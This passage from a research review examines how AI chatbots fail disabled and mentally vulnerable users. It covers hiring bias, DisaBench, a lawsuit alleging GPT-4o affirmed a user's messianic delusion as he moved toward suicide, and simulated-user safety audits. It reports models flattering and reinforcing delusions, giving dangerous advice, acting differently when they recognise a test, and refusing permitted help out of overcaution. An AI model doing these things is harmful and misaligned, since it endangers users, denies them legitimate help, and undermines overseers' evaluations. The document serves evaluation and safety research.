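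Treviranus is therefore right that proportional representation is too weak a goal. A developer can do better by recruiting more members of the group than proportional representation requires. With 100 members, the same test would detect the difference more than 99% of the time. This works only if the members have needs in common. If each has a different need, the developer has a sample of one for each need, and recruiting more people hardly helps.

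The Toronto centre has tried another remedy, which Treviranus calls the "lawnmower of justice". It cuts the top off the bell curve, so that typical people no longer dominate by number and the model has to learn from people at the edges. Treviranus describes it as a very early model and gives no measurements. Like distributionally robust optimization without group labels, it doesn't require anyone to say who is disabled, but errors in the data and users who approve of harmful answers could cause the same problems.

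The word "insignificant" in the fourth step has two meanings. A statistically insignificant result shows only that the data were inconclusive, so an assessor who takes it as proof of safety is mistaken. An assessor may also mean that the harm is real but small compared with the benefits. This is a moral judgement, and even someone who simply adds up welfare can reject it when the harm is severe. Treviranus doesn't count how often assessors reason in either way. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' unease, which shows that a company can set aside a few people's impressions because the average looks good.

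The Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends that developers test AI tools on cases far from the statistical average before release, report results for disabled people separately, and publish the lowest subgroup accuracy alongside the average. It considers separate results insufficient because they rely on the same statistics. It also recommends that nobody rely on AI for people or situations unlike those in its training data. This is hard to apply to a chat model because users and developers may not know when a situation is unlike the training data.

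### Whether a language model returns the average

A language model does not necessarily favor the average user, because it estimates $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of an answer $y$ given everything in the prompt $x$. If a user asks how to fry an egg and mentions being blind, the model can give an answer that would be rare among answers to the general public. Even a much simpler system, trained to predict a number with the smallest squared error, learns $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$, the average among cases that look alike rather than across the whole population.

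In 2015, Treviranus tested several machine learning models for guiding automated vehicles with an unusual case, a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards through intersections. All of them had the vehicle proceed, which would have run her over. The developers expected more data about wheelchairs to help, but when Treviranus retested the models with that data, they made the same decision with greater confidence, because the data showed wheelchairs moving forwards. Although this is a single scenario told without technical details, it clearly illustrates how a model can take account of a wheelchair and still fail its user by treating her as the average wheelchair user.

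Context therefore helps only if it reveals what makes someone's need unusual and the model has learned how that need should change its answer. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of how language models harm disabled people, gives examples of the second condition failing. A model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to find out whether an egg was done. A Deaf user who asked about careers got a list of jobs that Deaf people can have. The disability was part of the context in both cases, and the Deaf user might have got a better answer by not mentioning it.

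*Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 35 general questions about accessibility, such as how workplaces could become more welcoming to disabled people. On average, each model's answers covered between 44% and 64% of nine categories of disability. Vision, hearing and mobility came up often, but few models mentioned speech impairments in more than 30% of their answers. Mental health and developmental conditions were also neglected. An answer to a broad question needn't cover all nine categories, and the researchers limited the length of the answers. GPT-4.1 also wrote the first draft of the questions and judged the answers, which may have helped it to come first. The uneven coverage is still good evidence that when a question names no disability, models mention the best-known ones and leave out the rest.

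### When people with one label need opposite things

Group-robust training, which minimizes the loss of the worst-served group, assumes that what helps a group helps its members. This assumption can fail for a group as broad as "disabled". In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) note that people with cognitive or intellectual disabilities may need a synthetic voice to speak slowly, while people with visual impairments may find the usual speed too slow.

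Suppose a product must use one speaking speed for everyone, and most people do best at 160 words a minute. Ordinary training then settles close to that speed. Suppose also that half of the "disabled" group does best at 120 and half at 360.

| Listeners | Best speed | Distance from best at 160 | Distance from best at 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 160 | 0 | 80 |
| Disabled people who need slow speech | 120 | 40 | 120 |
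| Disabled people who prefer fast speech | 360 | 200 | 120 |

If the loss is the squared distance from a person's best speed, the disabled group's average loss is 20,800 at 160 words a minute. Group-robust training raises the speed to 240, which lowers the group's loss to its minimum of 14,400 but gives those who need slow speech a voice at twice their best speed. Treating the two kinds of disabled listener as separate groups would not help, because 240 is also the best compromise between their best speeds of 120 and 360.

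The remedy is a speed control. Disabled people can usually say what speed they want, so there is no need to guess. The same applies to much of what makes chat models hard to use, such as long paragraphs and inconsistent formatting. Guo and colleagues note that success on harder problems, such as recognizing deaf people's speech, had so far come from models customized for particular users. They warn that this could create two tiers of people, those for whom the general system works immediately and those who must first train their own.

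The speed example compares two different disabilities. A more specific label reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues point out that two people who identify as Deaf may still have very different access needs. One may prefer sign language and the other written English. A developer who divides the labels further to capture such differences ends up with groups too small to train on.

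### What alignment training did to disabled job candidates

Disabled people may also do badly because of what a model learns about them as a group. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested this by having language models choose between job candidates. The researchers used American labour statistics to invent 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations, and made eight versions of each CV by varying the candidate's stated sex, race (white or Black) and disability status. Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices, each between two different candidates, and a regression separated the effect of disability from those of qualifications, sex and race.

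The study included ten pairs of models, each made up of a model trained only to predict text and the same model after alignment, the later training that turns it into an assistant. The researchers measured the penalty as the logarithm of the odds of choosing a disabled candidate over an otherwise identical one without a disability. The penalty was $-0.035$ before alignment, and alignment added $-0.053$, an increase of 152%.

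The penalty is small in absolute terms. In 1,000 choices between otherwise identical candidates, the disabled candidate would win about 491 times before alignment and 478 times after. Across all 20 aligned models in the study, disabled candidates did about 6% worse than otherwise identical rivals, although some models favoured them.

The 152% increase in the disability penalty doesn't show that alignment taught the models a new prejudice, because alignment made them far more responsive to almost everything on the CV. Before alignment, their choices hardly depended on qualifications. Alignment increased the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%, more than it increased the disability penalty. In the matched models, the penalty was worth about 1.6 years of education before alignment and 0.9 years after. But disabled candidates still faced a penalty, while the advantages for women and Black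 candidates grew by 396% and 413%, more than the weights on qualifications did.

Human employers do much worse by this measure. A meta-analysis of experiments with fictitious applications found 41% fewer positive responses to disabled applicants, and a single American experiment found 26% fewer. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because these employers were deciding whether to reply to an applicant, whereas the models had to pick one of two. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that replacing a typical recruiter with one of these models might reduce discrimination against disabled people. But the same few models could screen applicants for thousands of employers, and someone rejected by one employer might then meet the same bias at the others.

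To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues examined the alignment data for Olmo-3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data. They used a language model to classify 110,295 examples from the safety portion and checked samples of the classifications by hand. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, nearly as often as race (5.1%) but less often than gender (5.8%). The gap was wider among examples that advocated equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

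This explanation is plausible but unproven. It covers one model family and one portion of its data, and nobody has retrained the model with more such examples to see whether the penalty shrinks. The researchers also suggest that disability may be harder to teach because norms about race and gender mostly require an employer to ignore the trait, while fair treatment of a disabled employee often requires the employer to notice the disability and change something.

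### A test that disabled people helped to build

Common safety tests would miss many of these failures because they look for slurs, threats and dangerous instructions. Kim and colleagues at Microsoft began DisaBench by asking more than 100 disabled people what goes wrong, in five online workshops. Experienced red-teamers also looked for failures in several models. Disabled contributors then helped turn the results into twelve categories of harm over five working sessions. They could in effect veto any category they didn't recognize as meaningful, even if the testers could measure it.

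The team wrote 175 prompts and gave them to three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Just under half were ordinary questions, and the rest tried to provoke prejudice, for instance by asking why people with visual impairments should not vote. Two of four annotators with experience of disability judged each of the 525 answers, without knowing which model had written it.

After a fifth person settled the disagreements, 23.6% of the answers counted as harmful. Stereotyping was the most common problem. Ordinary questions produced harmful answers about one time in seven. The rate of harmful answers was 37.3% for prompts about vision and 17.5% for those about neurodiversity and learning, so a single score for "disability" would have hidden a twofold difference. An automated classifier for policy violations and another for hate speech flagged only 1% to 2% of the answers that the annotators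 judged harmful.

The harms in DisaBench call for different remedies. The blind cook needed a more accurate answer and would have welcomed one. In another prompt, a person who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. A model that provides the list may strengthen their fear. When ordinary prompts carried this risk of reinforcing a mental health problem, half the answers were harmful. That figure is rough because the category had only a dozen prompts, including the provocative ones.

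The disabled annotators disagreed about 27% of the answers, and their agreement on pity was barely better than chance. Each tended to give the highest ratings to harms close to their own experience. The person who settled the disputes had experience of red-teaming but not of disability, and was less likely than the annotators to notice subtle harm. A panel of disabled people would have been a better choice. The workshops also recruited through an employee network, which would have missed disabled people without jobs. None of the authors was Deaf or hard of hearing.

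### The case against protection

Much of disability ethics warns against concluding from this evidence that disabled users need more protection. In 1972 Robert Perske, an American who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, argued for what he called the dignity of risk. He pointed out that other people learn by travelling alone, taking difficult jobs and falling in love, and sometimes they get hurt. Carers who remove all such risks from a disabled person's life also remove the chance to grow, and show that they expect little of the person. Perske accepted that some risks are foolish, but he thought safety could also be degrading.

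The principle counts against having a chat model refuse to discuss business plans whenever a user has mentioned bipolar disorder. Most people with the diagnosis are not in an episode at any one time, and some of them run businesses. A refusal would deprive them of useful advice and give them a reason to hide the diagnosis.

A related objection is that the word "vulnerable" makes the risk sound like a trait of the person, although on the social model much of it comes from the product. The word can also invite pity, and it gives others a reason to decide on the person's behalf. Developers can answer much of this objection by saying what someone is vulnerable to, and when.

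Disabled activists have long demanded a share in decisions that affect them, under the slogan "Nothing about us without us". The United Nations convention on disabled people's rights recognizes their legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to support them in exercising it. Newman-Griffis and colleagues complain that AI developers usually consult disabled people late, as testers of ideas that almost always come from people without disabilities. They want disabled people to take part from the start, when a team decides what problem to solve. By that standard, DisaBench gave its contributors real power by letting them veto categories, but only over how to measure harm. They had no say in whether a company released a model that did badly.

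The case for protection is strongest in an acute crisis. Dignity of risk depends on people being able to learn from a bad outcome and roughly understanding what they are risking. Someone who dies cannot learn from the outcome, and mania or psychosis can temporarily take away a person's understanding of the risk. People who have recovered from an episode sometimes say they wish someone had stopped them. In such a crisis, a short intervention can serve the person's own lasting aims, provided it ends when the crisis does. But if outsiders may declare a crisis whenever they dislike a choice, people lose the freedom to take risks that the principle is meant to protect.

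### A lawsuit by a user with bipolar disorder

A case now before a California court shows how these considerations can arise together in one person's conversations. Michael Lines, who learned in 2024 that he has bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in July 2026 after surviving a suicide attempt. The following account comes from Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which presents only his side.

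Lines began using ChatGPT in 2023 for recipes, weightlifting and career advice. By late 2024 he had told it about his diagnosis and medication. In February 2025 a manic episode on a flight led to an altercation and forced the plane to divert. On 1 March he told GPT-4o that he believed he was the "son of man", a biblical name for Jesus. When he worried that this was a delusion, the model replied that "doubt is part of the journey". Over the next four weeks it confirmed the belief, spoke to him as Jesus and encouraged him as he moved towards suicide. He attempted suicide and spent almost two weeks in hospital.

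Lines and his lawyers argue that the company had stored information about his illness and used it to keep him engaged instead of protecting him. In a Tech Justice Law press release, *OpenAI Ignored Internal Research*, they call theirs the first complaint against OpenAI to set out the particular risks to disabled people. None of its seven claims is for disability discrimination. Five concern defective design, failure to warn and negligence, including a claim that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence. The other two allege unfair business practices and, against Altman personally, carelessness in taking charge of safety before the launch. The complaint also alleges that the product denied Lines "full and equal advantages, privileges, and services" because of his disability. That wording resembles California's main civil rights law for businesses, but Lines makes no claim under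 it. He could therefore win without the court deciding whether a product that is especially dangerous to disabled people discriminates against them.

The design claims even rely on a kind of average. As the lawyers describe California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an "ordinary consumer" would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. They argue that an ordinary consumer would expect a chatbot not to encourage delusions in someone having a mental health crisis. This is a sensible way to apply the test to an unusual user, because people can expect a product to be safe for others as well as for themselves.

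Parts of the complaint are weak. The lawyers convert OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of 800 million users into about 800,000 people, but it is 560,000. They also infer that GPT-4o probably failed in 73% of critical mental health conversations, but that figure comes from a deliberately difficult test of a later model. Causation will also be hard to prove, because the episode on the plane came nearly three weeks before the first quoted reply that encouraged his belief. The product could still be at fault, because a model can make an existing episode much worse.

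Lines asks the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of self-harm or suicide, refuse requests for such methods, warn about psychological dependency, stop marketing ChatGPT without safety disclosures, and submit to independent audits. These measures would apply to everyone, so nobody would need to disclose a diagnosis or have the model infer one. A warning also fits the dignity of risk, because it informs people and leaves the choice to them. Ending a conversation fits less well, because it could cut off a nurse with a professional question or a person who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years and wants to talk about them. None of the measures would directly stop a model from telling someone that he is Jesus, which in this case went on for weeks before the attempt.

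Lines himself raised the possibility of delusion, and on 22 March he told ChatGPT that what it had written was false and was "GPT manipulation". An honest answer on either occasion might have protected him without overruling his judgement. By October 2025, after OpenAI had changed how it responds to people in distress, ChatGPT told him that it couldn't impersonate a divine being.

Honesty will not be enough in every case, because someone in a manic episode may never express doubt and may reject the truth when they hear it. A developer then has to decide when a model should stop cooperating, and for how long. People who have been through such episodes know things relevant to that decision that clinicians and engineers don't, including which interruptions helped them and which drove them away from help.

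## Testing with simulated vulnerable users

Before releasing a model, developers need to know how it responds to people in a crisis. Testing an untried chatbot on people in a manic or psychotic episode would be wrong, and ratings collected after release reveal little about harm to users who approve of the harmful answers. Researchers therefore increasingly test models on simulated vulnerable users, which are language models instructed to play people with a specified vulnerability.

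### How such a test works

The researcher first writes a profile of a simulated user, which usually covers what the user is vulnerable to and what they want from the conversation. One language model plays this user and talks to the chatbot being tested. A judge, usually a third model, then scores the chatbot's answers on a fixed scale.

Let $p$ be the profile and $c_{t-1}$ the conversation so far. At turn $t$, the simulated user $S$ writes a message $u_t$ and the target model $\pi$ replies with $y_t$:

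$$u_t\sim S(\cdot\mid p,\,c_{t-1}),\qquad y_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c_{t-1},\,u_t)$$

The profile appears only in the first expression, so the target model has to infer from the messages who it is talking to. After the last turn $T$, the judge gives a score $J(c_T)$, or $J(c_T,p)$ if the researcher also shows it the profile.

For the user with the restaurant plan, the profile might mention a week of almost no sleep and a wish for approval. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful), warm praise for the plan should score high, even though the simulated user welcomes it. The method suits people whose approval a model can win without helping them, because the score is meant to track harm rather than approval. A researcher can also run the same profile against two models, or change one detail in the profile, and compare the results.

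### Which users nine chatbots failed

The most detailed test of this kind is SIM-VAIL, from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). It combined five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment (a fear of abandonment and a need for constant reassurance). The simulated users wanted the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, reassure them so that they could avoid something, become someone to depend on, play down their symptoms, or glorify their condition.

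Each of the 30 resulting users talked three times to each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of $5\times 6\times 9\times 3=810$ conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. The median length was eight turns. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of mental health risk, including an overall measure of "concerning behavior", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn separately.

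Chatbots behaved most concerningly with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and least concerningly with those who had OCD, with depression and insecure attachment in between. They did worst when users glorified an extreme state, sought emotional dependence or wanted help with a risky action, and best when users mainly wanted reassurance. The combination of the user's condition and what they wanted also mattered. For example, chatbots were generally safe with the OCD users, but less so when those users sought dependence or planned something risky.

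Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute these differences to what they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. Agreement, comfort and encouragement help many people, but each can reinforce what keeps a particular person ill. Agreement strengthens a suspicion in someone prone to psychosis, and constant availability deepens the reliance of someone who fears abandonment. The scores fit this account. Harm tended towards overt danger with mania and psychosis, and towards dependence, avoidance and repeated reassurance with the other three vulnerabilities.

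As a control, the researchers simulated psychologically healthy adults who wanted the same six things. Conversations with these users scored significantly lower. The chatbots may have answered them differently, or the judge may have rated similar answers as less worrying because the user was healthy. The control doesn't show which explanation is right, but either would support testing with vulnerable users.

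Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply in mania and psychosis. Part of this rise may come from the test itself, because the simulated user had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a failure. To see whether the chatbot's earlier replies also contributed, the researchers replaced a reply that had scored at least 7 with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than in an unaltered copy of the conversation. This is good evidence that one bad reply makes later ones worse, although the effect is small on a ten-point scale.

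Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company. The exception was xAI, whose Grok 4 had the worst score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. This comparison was not entirely fair, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the user it was talking to. When GPT-5 played the user and judged the conversations instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9. That was still better than any other model's score, but the other models' scores came from the original set-up.

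### How far to trust the judge

A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the conversations much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.91 between their scores. But two language models can share a blind spot, so the comparison with people matters more. Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors, who gave 488 ratings of single exchanges, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply. The correlation between the doctors' ratings and the judge's was 0.49, higher than the 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange.

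If doctors often disagree, no judge can agree closely with all of them. Suppose that each doctor's rating combines a view that doctors share with a personal error unrelated to anyone else's. A standard correction then estimates how well the judge would match the average of a very large panel:

$$\frac{0.49}{\sqrt{0.41}}\approx 0.77$$

By the same reasoning, a single doctor would correlate with the panel at $\sqrt{0.41}\approx 0.64$. The judge therefore probably predicts medical opinion at least as well as one randomly chosen doctor. That is useful, but matching one doctor is not a high standard.

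This level of agreement is enough to compare averages. If the judge's random error on one conversation were as large as 2.5 points, its error on a model's average over 90 conversations would be only about 0.26 points, much smaller than the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The agreement is too weak to settle whether a particular reply was harmful. It also doesn't show whether the scale as a whole is too strict or too lenient, because the researchers subtracted each doctor's average rating before calculating the correlations. A judge that scored every reply three points too high would have had the same correlations.

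The doctors may not have been the ideal standard either. None of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist, and all the doctors saw only single exchanges, although much of the supposed harm builds up over a conversation. A psychiatrist who scored 270 whole conversations agreed with the judge more closely, with a coefficient of 0.73. But this psychiatrist was the study's lead author and had helped write the profiles. Microsoft, which employs another author and sells a rival chatbot that the study didn't test, paid for the doctors' ratings.

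### Advice that is safe only for some people

SIM-VAIL's users revealed their condition through what they wrote. Many people ask a question that reveals nothing, and a judge that sees only the question and the answer then has to imagine an average user. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, measured how much this changes the verdict. (The study's published version is *Safe for Whom?*)

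Researchers wrote 48 questions that anyone might ask about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability for each topic. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and nobody to turn to. OpenAI's o3 model rated every answer on a seven-point safety scale, once without a client profile and once for each client.

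Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5 (safe). For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe). The drop was similar for all three models and for both health and financial advice. Medium vulnerability lowered the score by about a point for health advice but hardly changed it for financial advice.

Reading about someone's troubles may have made the judge more cautious, but a profile didn't always lower the score. Financial advice for clients of low vulnerability scored up to a point higher with a profile than without one. To give an invented example, advice to put spare savings into shares suits someone with a secure job better than it suits people in general, but it could leave someone with credit card debt unable to pay the rent.

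The models in this first study had no information about the client, so a low score doesn't mean they ignored a warning. In a second study, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question, such as an income of $35,000 or $15,000 in credit card debt. They chose the facts using two rankings. Ten professionals per topic ranked 14 kinds of fact by their importance for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per topic ranked the same 14 by how likely they would be to mention them.

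Adding more facts to the question raised scores for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores given without a profile. Whether the researchers chose facts by the users' ranking or the professionals' made no significant difference, because the two largely agreed. In health, an average of 4.5 of the users' top five facts were also in the professionals' top five. People therefore say they would disclose most of what an adviser needs, although they may type something different in practice.

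The study doesn't establish why a gap remained. The models may have used the facts poorly, or the judge may have marked them down for not allowing for the nine or more other profile facts they weren't given. Kempermann and colleagues also didn't check their judge against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. A developer can act on the direction alone by giving the judge a range of user profiles, even when the tested model gets none.

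### Recognizing distress without acting on it

A model can score low because it missed a problem or because it detected the problem but responded badly. To find out which, *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user had a delusion. The study drew on 40 documented cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions to create 30 fictional people, each in two versions. In both versions, the person became steadily more distressed over 16 turns and ended by expressing thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. One version added a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was a conscious being or that the user had a divine mission.

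The study covered six models and 4,200 conversations. In conversations that included a delusion, fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it to any degree. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open-weight models. In conversations without a delusion, the figure was below 6% for every model.

The contrast was sharpest in the last four turns, when the danger was greatest. OLMo-3-7B, one of the small models, directed the user towards professional or other support in 37.2% of these replies when there was no delusion, but in only 8.3% when there was. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 offered help more often when a delusion was present. When the researchers had the models assess the user's distress before replying, every model rated it as moderate in at least 88% of these turns, whether or not there was a delusion. The weaker models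 could therefore recognize the distress, and their problem was mostly in how they responded.

The models that failed had usually been accepting the user's premises for several turns. Models that accepted them for many turns in a row offered help less often in the delusional conversations, but slightly more often in the others. Sympathy for the user's feelings didn't explain this difference between the two kinds of conversation. Clinicians treating psychosis try to acknowledge a patient's fear without agreeing that the feared thing is real, and the weaker models seldom did both.

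Aquilina and colleagues then tried to improve the four weaker models by changing their instructions. Asking a model to assess the user's distress first made it less likely to assist with harm in ordinary conversations, but not in conversations that involved a delusion. The only method that significantly reduced the confirmation of delusions was to ask the model whether the user seemed delusional and then have it plan a suitable response. When asked this question, OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the others.

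The automated judge agreed well with human annotators on safety (coefficients between 0.72 and 0.82) but less well on aspects of empathy (between 0.31 and 0.55). Two raters with clinical training agreed only moderately with the intended labels for which messages contained a delusion, so the two versions may be less distinct than they were designed to be.

The gap between noticing a problem and helping with it seems to extend beyond delusions. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help.

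### What tests of newer models have found

In August 2026, Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published the largest test so far. It covered 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who showed suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to users in an obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as stories and roleplay about suicide.

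Transluce made its simulated users more realistic by using anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how the models behind their programming interfaces differ from the apps most people use. Most studies, including SIM-VAIL, test only the programming interface, which leaves out an app's own instructions, filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) makes a similar comparison between interface and app for delusional and conspiratorial conversations.

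Improvement in obvious crises could partly reflect what researchers have chosen to measure. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most tests have focused on emergencies, which leaves less evidence about everyday conversations. A test made up only of emergencies would leave out the bereaved user who asks for quick help selling the family home. To cover a wider range, OpenAI developed its own public benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts.

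### How simulated users differ from real ones

All these results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real people. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They took 1,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot, each about a single task, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks.

Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators that relied on instructions alone wrote between 309 and 2,102, while one trained to imitate users wrote 90. Simulated users also tended to reveal more about their lives, express more joy and give more positive feedback. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier for a chatbot to handle, so tests that rely on them may make it look better than it is.

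Few of those conversations involved anyone in danger, but the finding matters for vulnerable users too. A simulated manic user may mention their lack of sleep in the first message because it is in the profile, whereas a real one may write only about restaurants.

Profiles can also turn people into stereotypes. *Who's Asking?* (2025) warns of this risk when researchers build simulated users from demographic traits or psychological scales, and adds that reconstructing real individuals from their data threatens their privacy. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reviews a study in which simulated customers differed less between groups than real customers did. If the same happens with simulated patients, a test with thirty profiles could cover far fewer than thirty kinds of people.

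People who judge realism may not notice when simulated users differ from real ones. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study rated 80% of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine, and only 1% as clearly artificial. But *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another mental health test, points out that nobody has settled what simulated conversations should resemble. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. A message can also be believable without being typical, so a thousand simulated manic users could each sound real even if most real manic users write nothing like them.

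Adversarial instructions to simulated users can make a model look too dangerous, just as cooperative users can make it look too safe. SIM-VAIL told its simulated users to write messages likely to produce a safety failure, although they could not ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Few real users plan their messages to make a chatbot fail. The effect grows when the test also uses the results of earlier attempts to refine later ones. In *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), between 53% and 87% of first attempts produced a harmful response, depending on the model, and repeated refinement raised the range to between 91% and almost 100%.

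Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor" because 30 profiles cannot cover every way a person may be vulnerable. The term is reasonable if it means that real users will run into other kinds of failure. But the average score may not be a minimum for real conversations, since users who aren't trying to cause failures may cause fewer.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. Long, tidy messages from a person supposedly in crisis could reveal it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested changed how safely it behaved, in different directions for different models. The paper also explains that this problem is hard to rule out, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and asking it afterwards doesn't reveal what it recognized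 while answering. SIM-VAIL's judge found no conversation in which a chatbot recognized the audit, but for these reasons that is only weak reassurance.

### More lifelike simulations and real conversations

One response to these problems is to simulate the person better. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that psychological problems sustain one another. For instance, anxiety may lead a person to avoid talking about a problem, which increases their isolation and worsens the anxiety. SimAI represents each person as a network of such links between events, thoughts, feelings, behaviour and bodily sensations.

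It uses one model, the Observer, to turn a short profile into a network, and another, the Actor, to play a person with that network. Because people don't always recognize or report what drives their behaviour, some of the links start out hidden and may emerge during the conversation. To train the Actor, the researchers had it hold several conversations for each network. The Observer then tried to reconstruct the network from each conversation, and training favoured the conversations that led to the most accurate reconstructions. The researchers expanded 516 published psychotherapy cases into 3,096 profiles for training.

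Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients from SimAI and three other simulators for 15 minutes each. SimAI received the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5. One interviewer praised a severely depressed patient for answering with little more than "Numb" and "Not sure", which is much closer to how an exhausted person might write than most simulators' long messages. SimAI's patients also varied the most when the researchers ran the same profile repeatedly. But interviewers gave SimAI only 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best rival, so some of that variety may have come from patients drifting away from the profile.

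The training shows that SimAI's patients behave consistently with a network that another model generated. This doesn't establish that the network matches what drives a real patient, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If the Observer's account of mania were wrong, training would make the Actor express the error more clearly.

In a safety test with 42 of these simulated users, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average risk, GPT-4o the highest, and Gemini 3 Pro was in between. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check using human role-play. With advice from psychiatrists who had treated similar patients, a researcher spent 116 turns playing Lee, a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by test messages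 from Lee, and human raters scored the replies.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were much safer than GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. SimAI's results agree for the three models both studies tested. This agreement is only modest support for the simulator, because a random ranking of those three would still have placed Claude as the safest one time in three.

Nicholls and colleagues also found that as the conversation grew longer, the less safe models tended to get worse, while the safer ones intervened more strongly. The safer models often drew on the relationship they had built with Lee, for example by taking responsibility for earlier replies that had encouraged him. A ten-turn test could therefore underestimate both how harmful the less safe models are and how well the safer ones intervene.

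Using real transcripts avoids the need to invent a user. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) obtained chat logs from people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They selected 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people, cut each one off after a user's message and had newer models write the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and adding 350 earlier messages raised this rate to 41.1%. The full logs contained 391,562 messages, or about 20,000 per person, while a complete SIM-VAIL conversation contains at most 20.

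| Study | Who wrote the user's messages | Length | Does the user react to the tested model? | Who scored the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | A language model | Up to 10 turns | Yes | Language models |
| Aquilina and colleagues | A language model | 16 turns | Yes | A language model |
| Nicholls and colleagues | A researcher | Up to 116 turns, plus a test message | No | People |
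| Moore and colleagues | Real users | Up to 20 messages in the main test | No | A language model |

Progress looks less reassuring in the real transcripts than in the simulations. The proportion of replies that encouraged or shared in delusional thinking rose from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 treated the user as a friend or romantic partner in 27.0% of its replies, compared with 13.6% for the older and smaller Haiku 4.5.

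GPT-5.4's 15.6% is also well above GPT-5.5's rate in *Lost in Delusion*, which stayed under 5%. The real conversations may have been harder for models than the simulated ones. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the models and definitions differ and Moore and colleagues deliberately chose parts of conversations in which the original chatbot had behaved badly.

A simulated user can respond to the model being tested, whereas in a replayed transcript the user's next message always responds to what the original chatbot wrote. A replay therefore can't show whether a better reply would have changed the conversation. It also leaves out the original app's memory and instructions. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the selected transcripts, most of which originally involved that model, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% in the originals. Some drop was likely because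 the researchers had chosen bad conversations, and a model won't repeat every bad reply. But they think the missing parts of the original product may also have contributed. If so, replays underestimate the danger in some real products.

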